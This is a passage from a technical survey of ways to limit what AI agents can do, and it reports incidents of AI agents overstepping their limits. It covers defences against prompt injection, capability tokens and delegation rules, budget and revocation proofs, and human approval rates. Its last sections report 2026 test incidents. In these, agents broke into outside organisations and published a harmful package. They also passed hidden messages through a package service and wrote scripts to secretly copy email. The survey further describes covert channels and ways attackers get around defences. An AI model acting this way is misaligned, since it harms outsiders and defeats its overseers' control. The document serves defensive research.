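| CaMeL, refusing such data | refused | refused | refused |
| Tracked capabilities | Dana sees the details and decides | never reaches the agent's model | Dana sees the details and decides |
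| Conflux | refused | refused | refused |
| SEAgent, standard policy | refused | refused | refused |

Only the list of payees lets the agent pay Alder and stops both thefts without asking Dana. This works because somebody confirmed account 1111 beforehand. The other designs would need the same confirmation to tell the two invoices apart.

### Attacks stopped and work completed

The next table gives the published results. AgentDojo has four settings (banking, workspace, Slack and travel) in which an agent performs ordinary tasks while reading text planted to divert it. The CaMeL figures come from its developers' 2025 evaluation, as Odersky and colleagues report them. Ranges show the lowest and highest results across settings or groups of tasks.

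| System | Test | Model | Year | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0 of 963 | 1.4–53.8% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | o4-mini (high) | 2025 | 1 of 963 | 62.5–81.4% |
| Tracked capabilities | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 0 of 963 | 40.0–64.3% |
| Tracked capabilities | AgentDojo | o4-mini (high) | 2026 | 1 of 963 | 47.6–68.6% |
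| Tracked capabilities | own test with secret files | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0 of 131 | 99.2% |
| Tracked capabilities | own test with secret files | MiniMax M2.5 | 2026 | 0 of 131 | 90.0% |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | ReAct-style agent | 2026 | 0% (39.1% undefended) | measured on API-Bank |
| SEAgent | API-Bank | ReAct-style agent | 2026 | no attacks in the test | 67.9–74.7% of calls correct (63.4–79.3% undefended) |
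| ScopeGate | own test of 48 forbidden calls | none needed | 2026 | 0 of 48 | 10 of 10 legitimate calls allowed in a separate test |
| Conflux | AgentDojo, read-only | small models | 2026 | not tested | not established |

The one successful attack on tracked capabilities was arguably not a breach. Text planted in a hotel's reviews recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention as a successful attack.

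Almost every system stops almost every attack in these tests, so the systems differ more in how many tasks they complete. Tracked capabilities, the system from Odersky and colleagues, completes far fewer tasks than CaMeL in some settings, although they describe its completion rates as within a comparable range. With o4-mini, CaMeL completes 81.4 per cent of the workspace tasks and tracked capabilities 52.9 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completes 1.4 per cent of the travel tasks and tracked capabilities 64.3 per cent. Tallam and Miller give a single figure of 67 per cent for CaMeL on AgentDojo, which does not show this variation.

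The comparison doesn't include undefended runs of the same models, so it doesn't show how much each defence reduces the work they complete. Both models date from 2025, and more capable ones might complete more tasks, but no model can complete a task that the rules forbid.

In other tests, Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote typed programs with undefended agents, which used the same models but called tools in the usual way. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the agents writing typed programs completed between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 completed 41.7 per cent with typed programs and 43.3 per cent without. These results suggest that writing typed code does little harm to agents' performance. They don't show how hiding data from the agent affects performance, since the customer-service functions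 return ordinary values rather than wrapped ones.

Their own test measures that more directly, using 12 ordinary tasks, each paired with 10 planted attacks, and 11 malicious requests. With secrets in plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked something in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With wrapped secrets, neither model leaked anything, and both completed more of the ordinary tasks. The designers wrote these tasks for their own system, and a trusted model handled any step that required reading the secrets.

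Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo to test SEAgent against attacks and API-Bank to measure useful work, so their results do not show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks its policies block. On a version of API-Bank that gives each task as a single request, the policies blocked two legitimate tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues propose labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an attacker's edit influence a medical record.

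On the original multi-turn tasks, with SEAgent's own memory component, correct calls fell from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent for tasks that need two tools, but only from 73.0 to 68.3 per cent on average over all tasks.

CaMeL also creates work for people. Each tool needs its own policy function, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will accumulate inconsistent rules. They propose three levels, in which the agent reads public data freely, asks before changing the user's own files, and needs stronger approval for irreversible actions such as payments. The user then gets fewer questions, but a tired user may still approve everything.

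### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who faces only a model's judgement can keep rewording the attack. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, the model GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28 per cent of trials when the planted text was crude, and in every trial when it presented the action as part of the user's task. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from zero to 57 per cent.

An attacker cannot get around a fixed rule about accounts or labels by rewording a command, so the attacker has to look for something the rule permits or a place where it does not apply. Even if payments are limited to a list of payees, a planted command can still cause a payment to the wrong supplier on the list. A strict CaMeL policy does not check a summary that Dana reads. Tallam and Miller describe a document whose summary repeats an instruction to forward the file, which the reader may then follow.

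SEAgent can ask the user about a suspicious flow, with an option to "always allow this pattern". If Dana chose that option for an honest invoice, a later hostile e-mail could use the same path from the mailbox to a payment.

Other attacks use the covert channels that these designs leave open. In CaMeL, a program could run a loop that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, and whoever runs the website could learn the number by counting the visits. Tallam and Miller describe a strict mode that treats actions inside such a loop as dependent on the secret. In TACIT, an agent could leak a bit by making a pure function take longer when the secret has a certain value, and Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee.

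Zero successful attacks on a benchmark shows only that the defence stopped the attacks in that benchmark, most of which do not adapt to the defence. ScopeGate's 40-round test used an adaptive attacker, but only one, with a small budget. A theorem like the one for Conflux covers every attacker, but only if its assumptions hold, and attackers can try to break them.

### Recording influence through a language model

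The provenance assumption is the hardest to satisfy. In an ordinary program, an interpreter can track an account number from an e-mail into a payment. It can't do this through a language model, because the output doesn't reliably show which parts of the input affected it. A provenance tracker that must never miss an influence therefore has to assume that every input influenced every output.

Conflux limits an agent to the rights shared by every author whose text it has read, which makes long runs difficult. If Dana's agent reads 20 e-mails and one is a newsletter whose author has no rights in the firm, the agent can no longer take any action that needs a permission. Starting a new run for each task restores the rights, but any notes passed to it from the old run must include their list of authors.

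CaMeL and tracked capabilities avoid much of the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. If Dana asks what the invoice says and the answer becomes part of the conversation, later planning could depend on it without a label. In their own system, the value stays wrapped from one request to the next, so the agent never reads it and cannot base any decision on what the invoice says.

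SEAgent clears the agent's memory and the graph after each round. A separate model then selects the old entries that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores each entry with its source. That model can only select entries, not rewrite them, so text from a website does not come back as if the user had written it.

Even a complete record of the text an agent reads would miss some influences on the agent. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a mail gateway and uses it to deliver a genuine message from one person while holding back a conflicting message from another. The record lists only the author of the delivered message, although the attacker decided what the agent would read.

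People can also remove authors from the record by copying text. In the paper's example, Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document, and the system lists only Ava as its author. Similarly, if Dana read the account number in the invoice and typed it into a new request, Conflux would treat her as the only author and allow the payment. That would be right if she had telephoned Alder to confirm the number but wrong if she had copied it without checking, and the record would be the same in both cases.

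## How can rights be passed on, widened and withdrawn without losing the bound?

Dana's agent might hand parts of its work to other agents, each of which would need some of its rights. If the agent could give a helper more rights than it holds itself, it could get around any limit by creating a helper to do what the limit forbids.

### The rule for passing rights on

Let a grant be a right that somebody issues to an agent, and write *A*(*g*) for the set of calls that grant *g* permits. A call includes its arguments and the time at which it happens. The holder of *g* may derive a new grant *g*′ for someone else only if

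*A*(*g*′) ⊆ *A*(*g*).

Suppose Dana issues *g*₀, its holder derives *g*₁ from it, the next holder derives *g*₂, and so on. Every grant in the chain stays within *g*₀. This is true of *g*₀. If it is true of *g*ₙ, it is also true of *g*ₙ₊₁, because by the rule *A*(*g*ₙ₊₁) lies inside *A*(*g*ₙ), which lies inside *A*(*g*₀). The proof holds for chains of any length, even if the holders are dishonest. It also holds when a holder derives several grants from one, because the grants then form a tree in which each grant has a single path back to *g*₀, and the same proof applies along that path.

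The rule limits each grant, but an agent that holds grants from two people can still combine them, as the mail assistant combined reading and sending.

In seL4 and CHERI, one base system checks every copy of a right. Dana's agents may run on computers that belong to different companies and share no kernel. The grant then has to travel as data, in a token that the resource owner can check.

### Macaroons

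In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) proposed a token whose holder can narrow its rights without contacting the service that issued it. The token is built with HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short, random-looking value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, and the value does not reveal the key.

The service keeps a secret root key *K* and picks a random identifier *id* for each token. A restriction on the token is called a caveat. Each caveat adds one link to a chain:

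```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)      first token:    id, s0
s1 = HMAC(s0, c1)      narrower token: id, c1, s1
s2 = HMAC(s1, c2)      narrower still: id, c1, c2, s2
```

Only the last value in the chain, the signature, travels with the token. To check a token, the service looks up *K* from *id*, recomputes the chain from the caveats in the token, and compares the result with the signature. It then tests every caveat against the request and refuses unless all of them hold.

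A holder can add a caveat because the signature it holds is the key for the next link. Removing the last caveat would require the previous signature, which the holder does not have and could recover only by working out an HMAC key from its output. Removing an earlier caveat would also change every later link.

Adding a caveat can never widen a token, because the service requires every caveat to hold. With an added caveat *c*, the token permits only the calls in *A*(*g*) that also satisfy *c*. Macaroons therefore obey the delegation rule by construction.

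### Three hops

Suppose the payment gateway issues a macaroon to Dana's main agent and records the first terms under its identifier. The agent passes a narrower token to a buying agent, which passes one to a paper agent, which passes one to a helper:

| Holder | Action | Resource | Expiry | Budget | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | pay, view balance | all listed suppliers | 18:00 | £1,000 | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*) |
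| Buying agent | pay, view balance | Alder, Birch | 12:00 | £600 | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) |
| Paper agent | pay | Alder | 11:00 | £500 | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) |
| Helper | pay | Alder | 10:30 | £480 | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, *c*₃) |

At 10:20 the helper can pay Alder £480. At 10:40 it might try several ways round its expiry time:

- It could delete *c*₃ and present the rest with *s*₃. The gateway would compute *s*₂, which does not match.
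- It could add a caveat that reads "before 20:00". The gateway would still apply "before 10:30".
- It could ask the paper agent for the paper agent's own token. That would work until 11:00, but the helper would still be inside the first grant.

Macaroons are also quick to make. In the 2014 tests, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while a signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458. However, only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking requires the root key, and anyone who holds that key can also forge macaroons. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes an alternative, Biscuit, which uses chained public-key signatures so that other parties can check a token offline.

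This limitation also affects the agents along the chain. *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that they cannot verify the signature and have to rely on the plain-text caveats. If the buying agent showed the paper agent false caveats, the paper agent might add too few of its own. The final token would still be within the first grant, but it might permit more than the paper agent intended.

A chain of keyed hashes gives this protection only if each recipient gets a different key. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) examines agents that share a single HMAC key. A valid HMAC then proves that one of these agents produced the message, but any of them could have written wider rights into it than the first sender granted.

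### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies the delegation rule to AI agents. A policy engine outside the model checks each call the model proposes. If the call passes, the engine signs a token for one action on one resource, tied to one agent and session, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. A gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the sample policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

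An agent may pass its token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows that pair of agent types. Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. The child's token must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Because *d* falls with every delegation, a token that starts with *d* = 3 can be delegated at most three times. The rule is stricter than a macaroon's in that the action and resource must stay the same. The buying agent could not narrow a token from "Alder or Birch" to "Alder" only, and would need a new token from the policy engine.

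The delegating agent signs each hop. The gateway walks the chain from the last token back to the first. At every hop it checks the signature, compares the child's limits with the parent's limits as recorded at the time of delegation, and checks whether anyone has revoked the token. It finishes by checking the engine's signature on the first token.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, with 949 attacks, and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark with 1,054:

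| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeed, undefended | With AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

Without attacks, completion fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only at the agent's text, used an argument that the policy did not protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted.

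Both benchmarks test single agents, so these figures show the effect of the checks on calls but provide little evidence about delegation. The evidence on delegation comes from controlled scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or reuse it in another session. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds.

### Several children and one budget

AgentCap's rule on *b* compares each child with its parent. Suppose a parent may make 10 calls and delegates to three children, each with a limit of 10. Every child obeys the rule, but the four tokens together permit 40 calls. If each child delegates to three more, and each of those to another three, there are 40 tokens and 400 permitted calls. Under this rule alone, the delegation depth limits the length of each chain but not the number of branches.

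Expiry times do not have this problem. If every child's token expires by 11:00, none can be used after that, however many children there are. Spending adds up across children, so a limit on the total has to count what they all spend. The delegation rule cannot enforce such a limit because it checks each call separately.

There are two ways to keep the count. One is to split the budget, so that whatever a parent gives a child leaves the parent's own balance. Let *b*ᵢ be the balance of token *i* and *S* the total spent, and let the first token start with £1,000. Three kinds of step can change these numbers:

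- **Pay:** token *i* spends *x*, where 0 < *x* ≤ *b*ᵢ. Its balance falls by *x*, and *S* rises by *x*.
- **Delegate:** token *i* gives *x* to a new child, where 0 < *x* ≤ *b*ᵢ. The parent's balance falls by *x*, and the child's balance starts at *x*.
- **Return:** a child gives unspent money back to its parent.

Each step keeps the sum of all balances plus *S* at £1,000, and no balance goes below zero, so *S* never exceeds £1,000, however many agents, payments and delegations there are. With a single agent, this is the same as the budget proof for the payment gateway.

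The other way is to count each payment against the paying token and all its ancestors. Each token has a limit, and the gateway records how much that token and its descendants have spent. A payment goes ahead only if it fits within what remains of the limit on the paying token and on every token above it. This also keeps total spending within £1,000, because every payment counts against the first token.

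Suppose the main agent has £1,000, and a buying agent and a travel agent each ask it for £600:

| Event | Compare child with parent only | Split the budget | Charge every ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agent asks for £600 | gets £600 | gets £600 | gets a limit of £600 |
| Travel agent asks for £600 | gets £600 | gets the remaining £400 | gets a limit of £600 |
| Buying agent spends all it can | £600 | £600 | £600 |
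| Travel agent spends all it can | £600 | £400 | £400 |
| Main agent spends all it can | £1,000 | nothing | nothing |
| Total | £2,200 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

Splitting a budget can leave money idle with an agent that does not need it. Charging ancestors avoids this, but every payment has to be checked against one shared, current record. In both cases, a signed token is not enough, because the signature does not show how much the holder has already spent. If two gateways check the same token offline, the holder can spend the budget once at each.

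### Withdrawing a right

Suppose Dana learns at 10:05 that someone has taken over the paper agent, whose token lasts until 11:00. How long the thief can use the token depends on how Dana can withdraw it:

| Method | The right ends | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | at 11:00, after 55 minutes | a clock at the gateway |
| Revocation list, with a copy refreshed every 5 minutes | by 10:10 | a way to distribute the list |
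| Fresh proof required, each lasting 1 minute | by 10:06 | a service that issues the proofs |
| Revocation list, consulted on every call | at the next call | a list that is always reachable |
| Forwarder | at the next call | a forwarder that handles every call |

Expiry needs no contact between Dana and the gateway, so it still works if she never notices the theft. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay before a stolen token stops working, but agents have to renew their tokens more often. Under the delegation rule, no child's token can outlive its parent's.

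A revocation list names tokens that the gateway should refuse. It must also cover every token derived from a revoked one. Otherwise, the thief could keep using a child token made before 10:05. AgentCap prevents this by checking for revocation at every hop. With macaroons, the gateway recomputes *s*₂ while computing *s*₃, so a list that contains *s*₂ can also stop the helper. The gateway can instead delete the root key, which invalidates every token in the tree, including the main agent's.

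Macaroons can also carry a third-party caveat, which requires the holder to present a recent proof from another service. Dana could require a proof, valid for one minute, that she has not withdrawn the token. If she withdraws it, the service stops issuing proofs, and the right ends when the last proof expires.

The forwarder, the caretaker that Alice placed between Bob and Carol, adds a step to every call, and calls through it fail while it is offline. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons partly to avoid sending every request through an intermediary.

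If the gateway keeps a correct total, the budget stops the thief from spending more than £500 with the paper agent's token, whether the delay is one minute or 55. Withdrawal cannot recover that money or any data the agent has already read.

AgentCap can also withdraw rights automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent after each refused or suspicious call. Three such calls in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses its write rights after the second and all its rights after the third. Each normal call raises the score by 1 per cent of its distance from 1, so an agent recovers from a single bad call after 79 normal ones. An attacker who waited that long between attempts would never lose any rights. The score is a useful alarm, but the limit on rights still depends on the gateway refusing each bad call.

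### Tasks that can only lose rights

Withdrawing an agent's rights after an incident may be too late if the agent can read a secret and send it away within a second. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, 2026), a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, has the system remove rights before the agent receives the secret.

When a task starts, the system fixes a ceiling on its rights. The ceiling includes only rights that the person who started the task, the agent service, the resource owners and an approved template for this kind of task all permit. During the task, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can remove rights but never restore them. An operator declares in advance which events trigger it and which rights each event removes. The reduction applies to all the work in the task, including work the agent has delegated.

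Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team:

1. The ceiling permits the agent to fetch the report, read the two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post the summary. It lasts ten minutes.
2. The agent requests the report. The software that runs the agent's tool calls holds back the report and starts removing the rights to contact the processor.
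3. Every component that enforces the rules stops using the old rights and confirms the change. If any confirmation is missing, the report stays locked.
4. The agent receives the report and reads the ledgers. A planted note in one of them tells it to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to do so, and the software refuses, because the right no longer exists. The network would also block a direct connection.

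The third step matters because parts of a task may run in parallel. If the agent received the report first, a helper could send it out before the ratchet took effect. The summary can contain only a status and totals in a fixed format, so it leaves little room for the account history.

This is Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file, extended across several machines, and it has the same drawback. If a task needs a removed right, somebody has to authorise a new task in a fresh environment. Protected data passed to the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lifts them.

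If a task keeps failing because it lacks a right, the system can also recommend a wider template for future runs, and a policy owner decides whether to adopt it. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, so refusals alone should not justify more rights.

The published design includes no measurements and assumes that each task acts with one fixed authority. According to Silverlock, no one can yet build a complete system for an agent that serves several people with different rights. Limiting such an agent to the rights those people all share has the same drawback as in Conflux.

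### Policies that change during a task

For some tasks, nobody can list all the rights the agent will need at the start. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail. Until the agent reads the list, nobody knows that it must also summarise recent mail and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service.

Progent keeps a policy of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the proposed policy with the current one. If the proposed policy allows only calls that the current one already allows, the change takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, even if it also removes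 some rights.

In the example, the policies change as follows:

| Point in the task | Proposed policy | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | search for the one e-mail | first policy |
| After reading the list | also read mail and post to Slack | wider, needs approval |
| After looking up the user's Slack name | post only to that name | narrower, automatic |
| After reading mail with a planted command | also send mail to a stranger | wider, needs approval |

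Between approvals, the agent's rights can only shrink, however many steps it takes, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could cause Progent's model to relax the policy. With the solver, the model can still propose that change but cannot make it alone.

The solver cannot distinguish the legitimate request to post to Slack from the attacker's request to send mail, because both widen the policy and both come from text in an e-mail. Whoever approves the requests has to decide which to allow.

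Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. For these tests they approved every request automatically, to represent a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. The first policy, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent.

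When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, the rate fell to zero. The reviewer had to behave like a user with strong security awareness, who would, for example, reject a payment rule without a fixed recipient, so the result doesn't show how most people would behave. Even a careful reviewer might struggle on Agent Security Bench, where many of the successful attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

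Only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The policies can also be too narrow. In a comparison by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao using GPT-4o, agents under attack completed 59.6 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with Progent and 74.9 per cent with AgentCap. Progent often blocked legitimate calls whose arguments its model had not predicted.

### Each approval restarts the proof

The proof for Progent has a gap at every approval. Suppose a person approves policy *P*₁, the agent narrows it, and the person then approves a wider policy *P*₂. The induction shows that the agent stays within *P*₁ until the second approval and within *P*₂ afterwards, but it does not relate *P*₁ to *P*₂. *P*₂ is a new starting point, like the initial grant in the toy system, and someone has to check that it is acceptable.

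The argument still does not depend on the number of actions, but it does depend on the number of approvals. Like the filter that misses one bad request in a thousand, an approver who sometimes errs will probably let a dangerous request through after seeing enough of them.

An outer limit can contain such mistakes. Progent lets an organisation set rules that apply to every task and that no change to a task's policy can override. If a rule forbids payments above £1,000, no approval during the task can permit them.

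The approver's own rights also limit what an agent can gain. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt count a delegation as valid only if the system has recorded it, it has not expired or been revoked, and it lies within the issuer's authority. They also hold that consent does not create authority, so if Omar approves a payment he has no right to make, his approval should change nothing. Approval then becomes another delegation, and the agent never gains a right that none of its approvers held. Conflux does not yet apply delegations while an agent runs, so its theorem covers only fixed permissions.

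### How often people approve

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its standard manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97 per cent.

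Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

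The testers worked in a practice environment, and some might have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which a language model decides instead. That model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Assuming that each decision is independent, these rates give the following chances that a dangerous request gets through:

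| Approver | Dangerous requests caught | At least one of 1 approved | At least one of 10 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 13.6% | 86% | almost certain |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 89% | 11% | 69% |
| A hypothetical approver | 99% | 1% | 10% |

Claude Code limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The user then makes the decisions, although people did worse in the experiment.

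The model that approves actions receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so neither can persuade it to approve an action. In an earlier test, it still allowed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to overwrite the code's history. Progent's solver can compare two policies because both consist of exact rules, but no solver can compute which commands such a request covers.

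When one agent gives a task to another, its instruction appears where the user's request normally would, so the second agent's actions can look as if the user had authorised them. Claude Code therefore checks the task when an agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions when the results come back.

People also approve actions long before they happen. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Approving a standing rule this broad once widens the agent's rights for every later task, and a proof that starts from those rights guarantees very little.

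Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Silverlock also proposes that people approve task templates and a few high-risk actions instead of every step. They would then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each, but neither Silverlock nor Anthropic has tested whether people spot a dangerous template more often than a dangerous command.

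## What happens to the bound when an agent uses the internet and deals with people?

When a user approves a wider policy for an agent, the new rights pass through the owner's base system, which can record and later withdraw them. An agent on the internet can also gain rights from people and services outside that system.

### The device at the edge of the graph

Miller and Shapiro divide the world into the computational system, which contains every object of interest to the analysis, and the external world, which is everything else. "Devices" are primitive objects on the boundary that have some connection to the outside. A program can affect the external world only by sending a message to an output device that it can access. The external world can affect a program only through an input device that has access to it. Miller and Shapiro do not explain how a device connects to the outside.

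Inside the boundary, an agent can cause an effect only through a chain of references, so an analyst can search the reference graph and rule out any effect that no chain reaches. The search stops when it reaches a device. This matters little for a lamp, which can only be on or off, but a network link leads to millions of services and people, and the graph doesn't show what they will do when asked.

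Suppose that Dana gives her agent a single outside right, to exchange messages with any address on the internet. The agent's authority then includes whatever any outsider will do for a stranger who sends the right message. It also grows in stages, because one outsider's reply may contain what another outsider requires. Let *K*₀ be the data that the agent has at the start. Then

*K*ₙ₊₁ = *K*ₙ ∪ {every reply that an outsider would send to a message composed from *K*ₙ}

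and the agent's outside authority covers every effect that outsiders produce along the way. Here are five invented services:

| Service | What it requires | What the requester gets |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail provider | nothing | an e-mail address |
| Site for sharing software | an e-mail address | an account that can publish programs |
| Hosting company | an e-mail address and a payment | a rented computer |
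| Marketplace for odd jobs | an e-mail address and a payment | a person who runs errands |
| Bank | a passport, shown in person | a bank account |

An agent with no money can get the e-mail address and then the publishing account. If it may also make payments, it can rent the computer and hire the person, who can open a bank account with their own passport.

The calculation resembles the one for the capabilities that a CHERI program can reach, but Dana's agent depends on rules written by outsiders rather than fixed by the processor. Nobody has a complete list of these rules, and any outsider may change its own at any time. The proof about Dana's own base system remains true because the agent only uses its network link.

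The replies in this example are plain data, which in Miller and Shapiro's model can provide information but never access. On the web, text can also provide access, as a leaked key does.

Dana may also be unable to revoke rights that the agent gained outside. She can revoke the agent's token, but the rented computer is not in her graph, so a program the agent had started there would keep running. None of that program's actions would pass through her gateway.

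### Three incidents in July 2026

Three organisations reported in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had acted against real outsiders during tests of their hacking skills.

OpenAI reported on 26 August that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but both limits failed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

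On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations in six test runs, the earliest in April. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, and a misconfiguration had left internet access open when everyone believed it was closed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 tests with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July. No barrier failed, because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, but nothing limited what the agents did with it.

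METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read in full, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their counts are therefore estimates. The other two accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests. Both organisations say they intend to work with METR on an outside review.

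### Services that open accounts for anyone

A graph search can rule out a right only if the graph includes every party who might grant it. A service that opens accounts for strangers grants rights, but Dana's graph does not include it, so the search cannot rule those rights out.

One of Anthropic's agents gained rights in this way. It set out to open an account with a public software registry, which required an e-mail address, and to get an address it needed a phone number. The agent found no free phone service and failed to get money for a paid one. It then found an e-mail provider that would give it an address without a phone number, and opened the account. It published a harmful package on the registry, and about 15 outside computers ran the package before the registry removed it roughly an hour later.

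Some providers in this case checked who was asking, and their checks worked, but the outcome was the same because one provider had a weaker check. Identity checks by outsiders therefore restore the bound only if every outsider who grants the same right applies one, and Dana cannot make them do so.

She does control which addresses her agent can reach. If a gateway handles all the agent's traffic and allows only listed destinations, the calculation only needs to cover what the listed services will do. An analyst can examine those services if there are only a few.

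The list has to cover actions as well as addresses. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Sites that supply software often accept contributions from anyone with an account, and in the most serious case an agent tried to add malicious code to a public project on such a site. A gateway that allowed downloads from the site but no contributions would have blocked this. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to these tests.

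An agent that only has permission to download may still be able to write. METR found that OpenAI's agents could leave messages for one another with only the minimal permissions for installing software packages, because the package service did not keep its users' activity separate. Lampson found the same kind of channel in file locks.

A similar list for e-mail would limit who can receive an agent's messages. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. If it had, a gateway with a fixed list of recipients would have refused the copies.

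### Purchases and hired labour

The payment gateway's invariant limits how much money leaves Dana's account, but the agent can use that money to buy new rights. With £10, it might rent a computer for a month and run programs there, outside every limit that Dana enforces. The proof about the budget would still be correct, but Dana could no longer infer from it which computers the agent can use, because that conclusion assumes that new rights come only from the initial grant.

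A hired person can do things for an agent that a rented computer cannot, such as passing identity checks, signing documents, handling objects and entering buildings. An identity check would find a real person with a genuine document, who may not know that an AI system is giving the instructions.

The surest measure is to give the agent no right to pay. Lack of money stopped Anthropic's agent from buying a phone number, but the agent then used a free service. An agent without access to the firm's money might also receive money through accounts it opens elsewhere, or persuade somebody to pay on its behalf.

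If the agent has to make payments, Dana can limit it to a list of approved payees, as in ScopeGate, that excludes any business selling computing, accounts or people's time. Paying a paper supplier that delivers only to the firm's address gives the agent few new rights. The July incidents involved open network paths, software flaws and free services, so they provide little evidence about how well an agent could hire and direct people.

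### People persuaded to act

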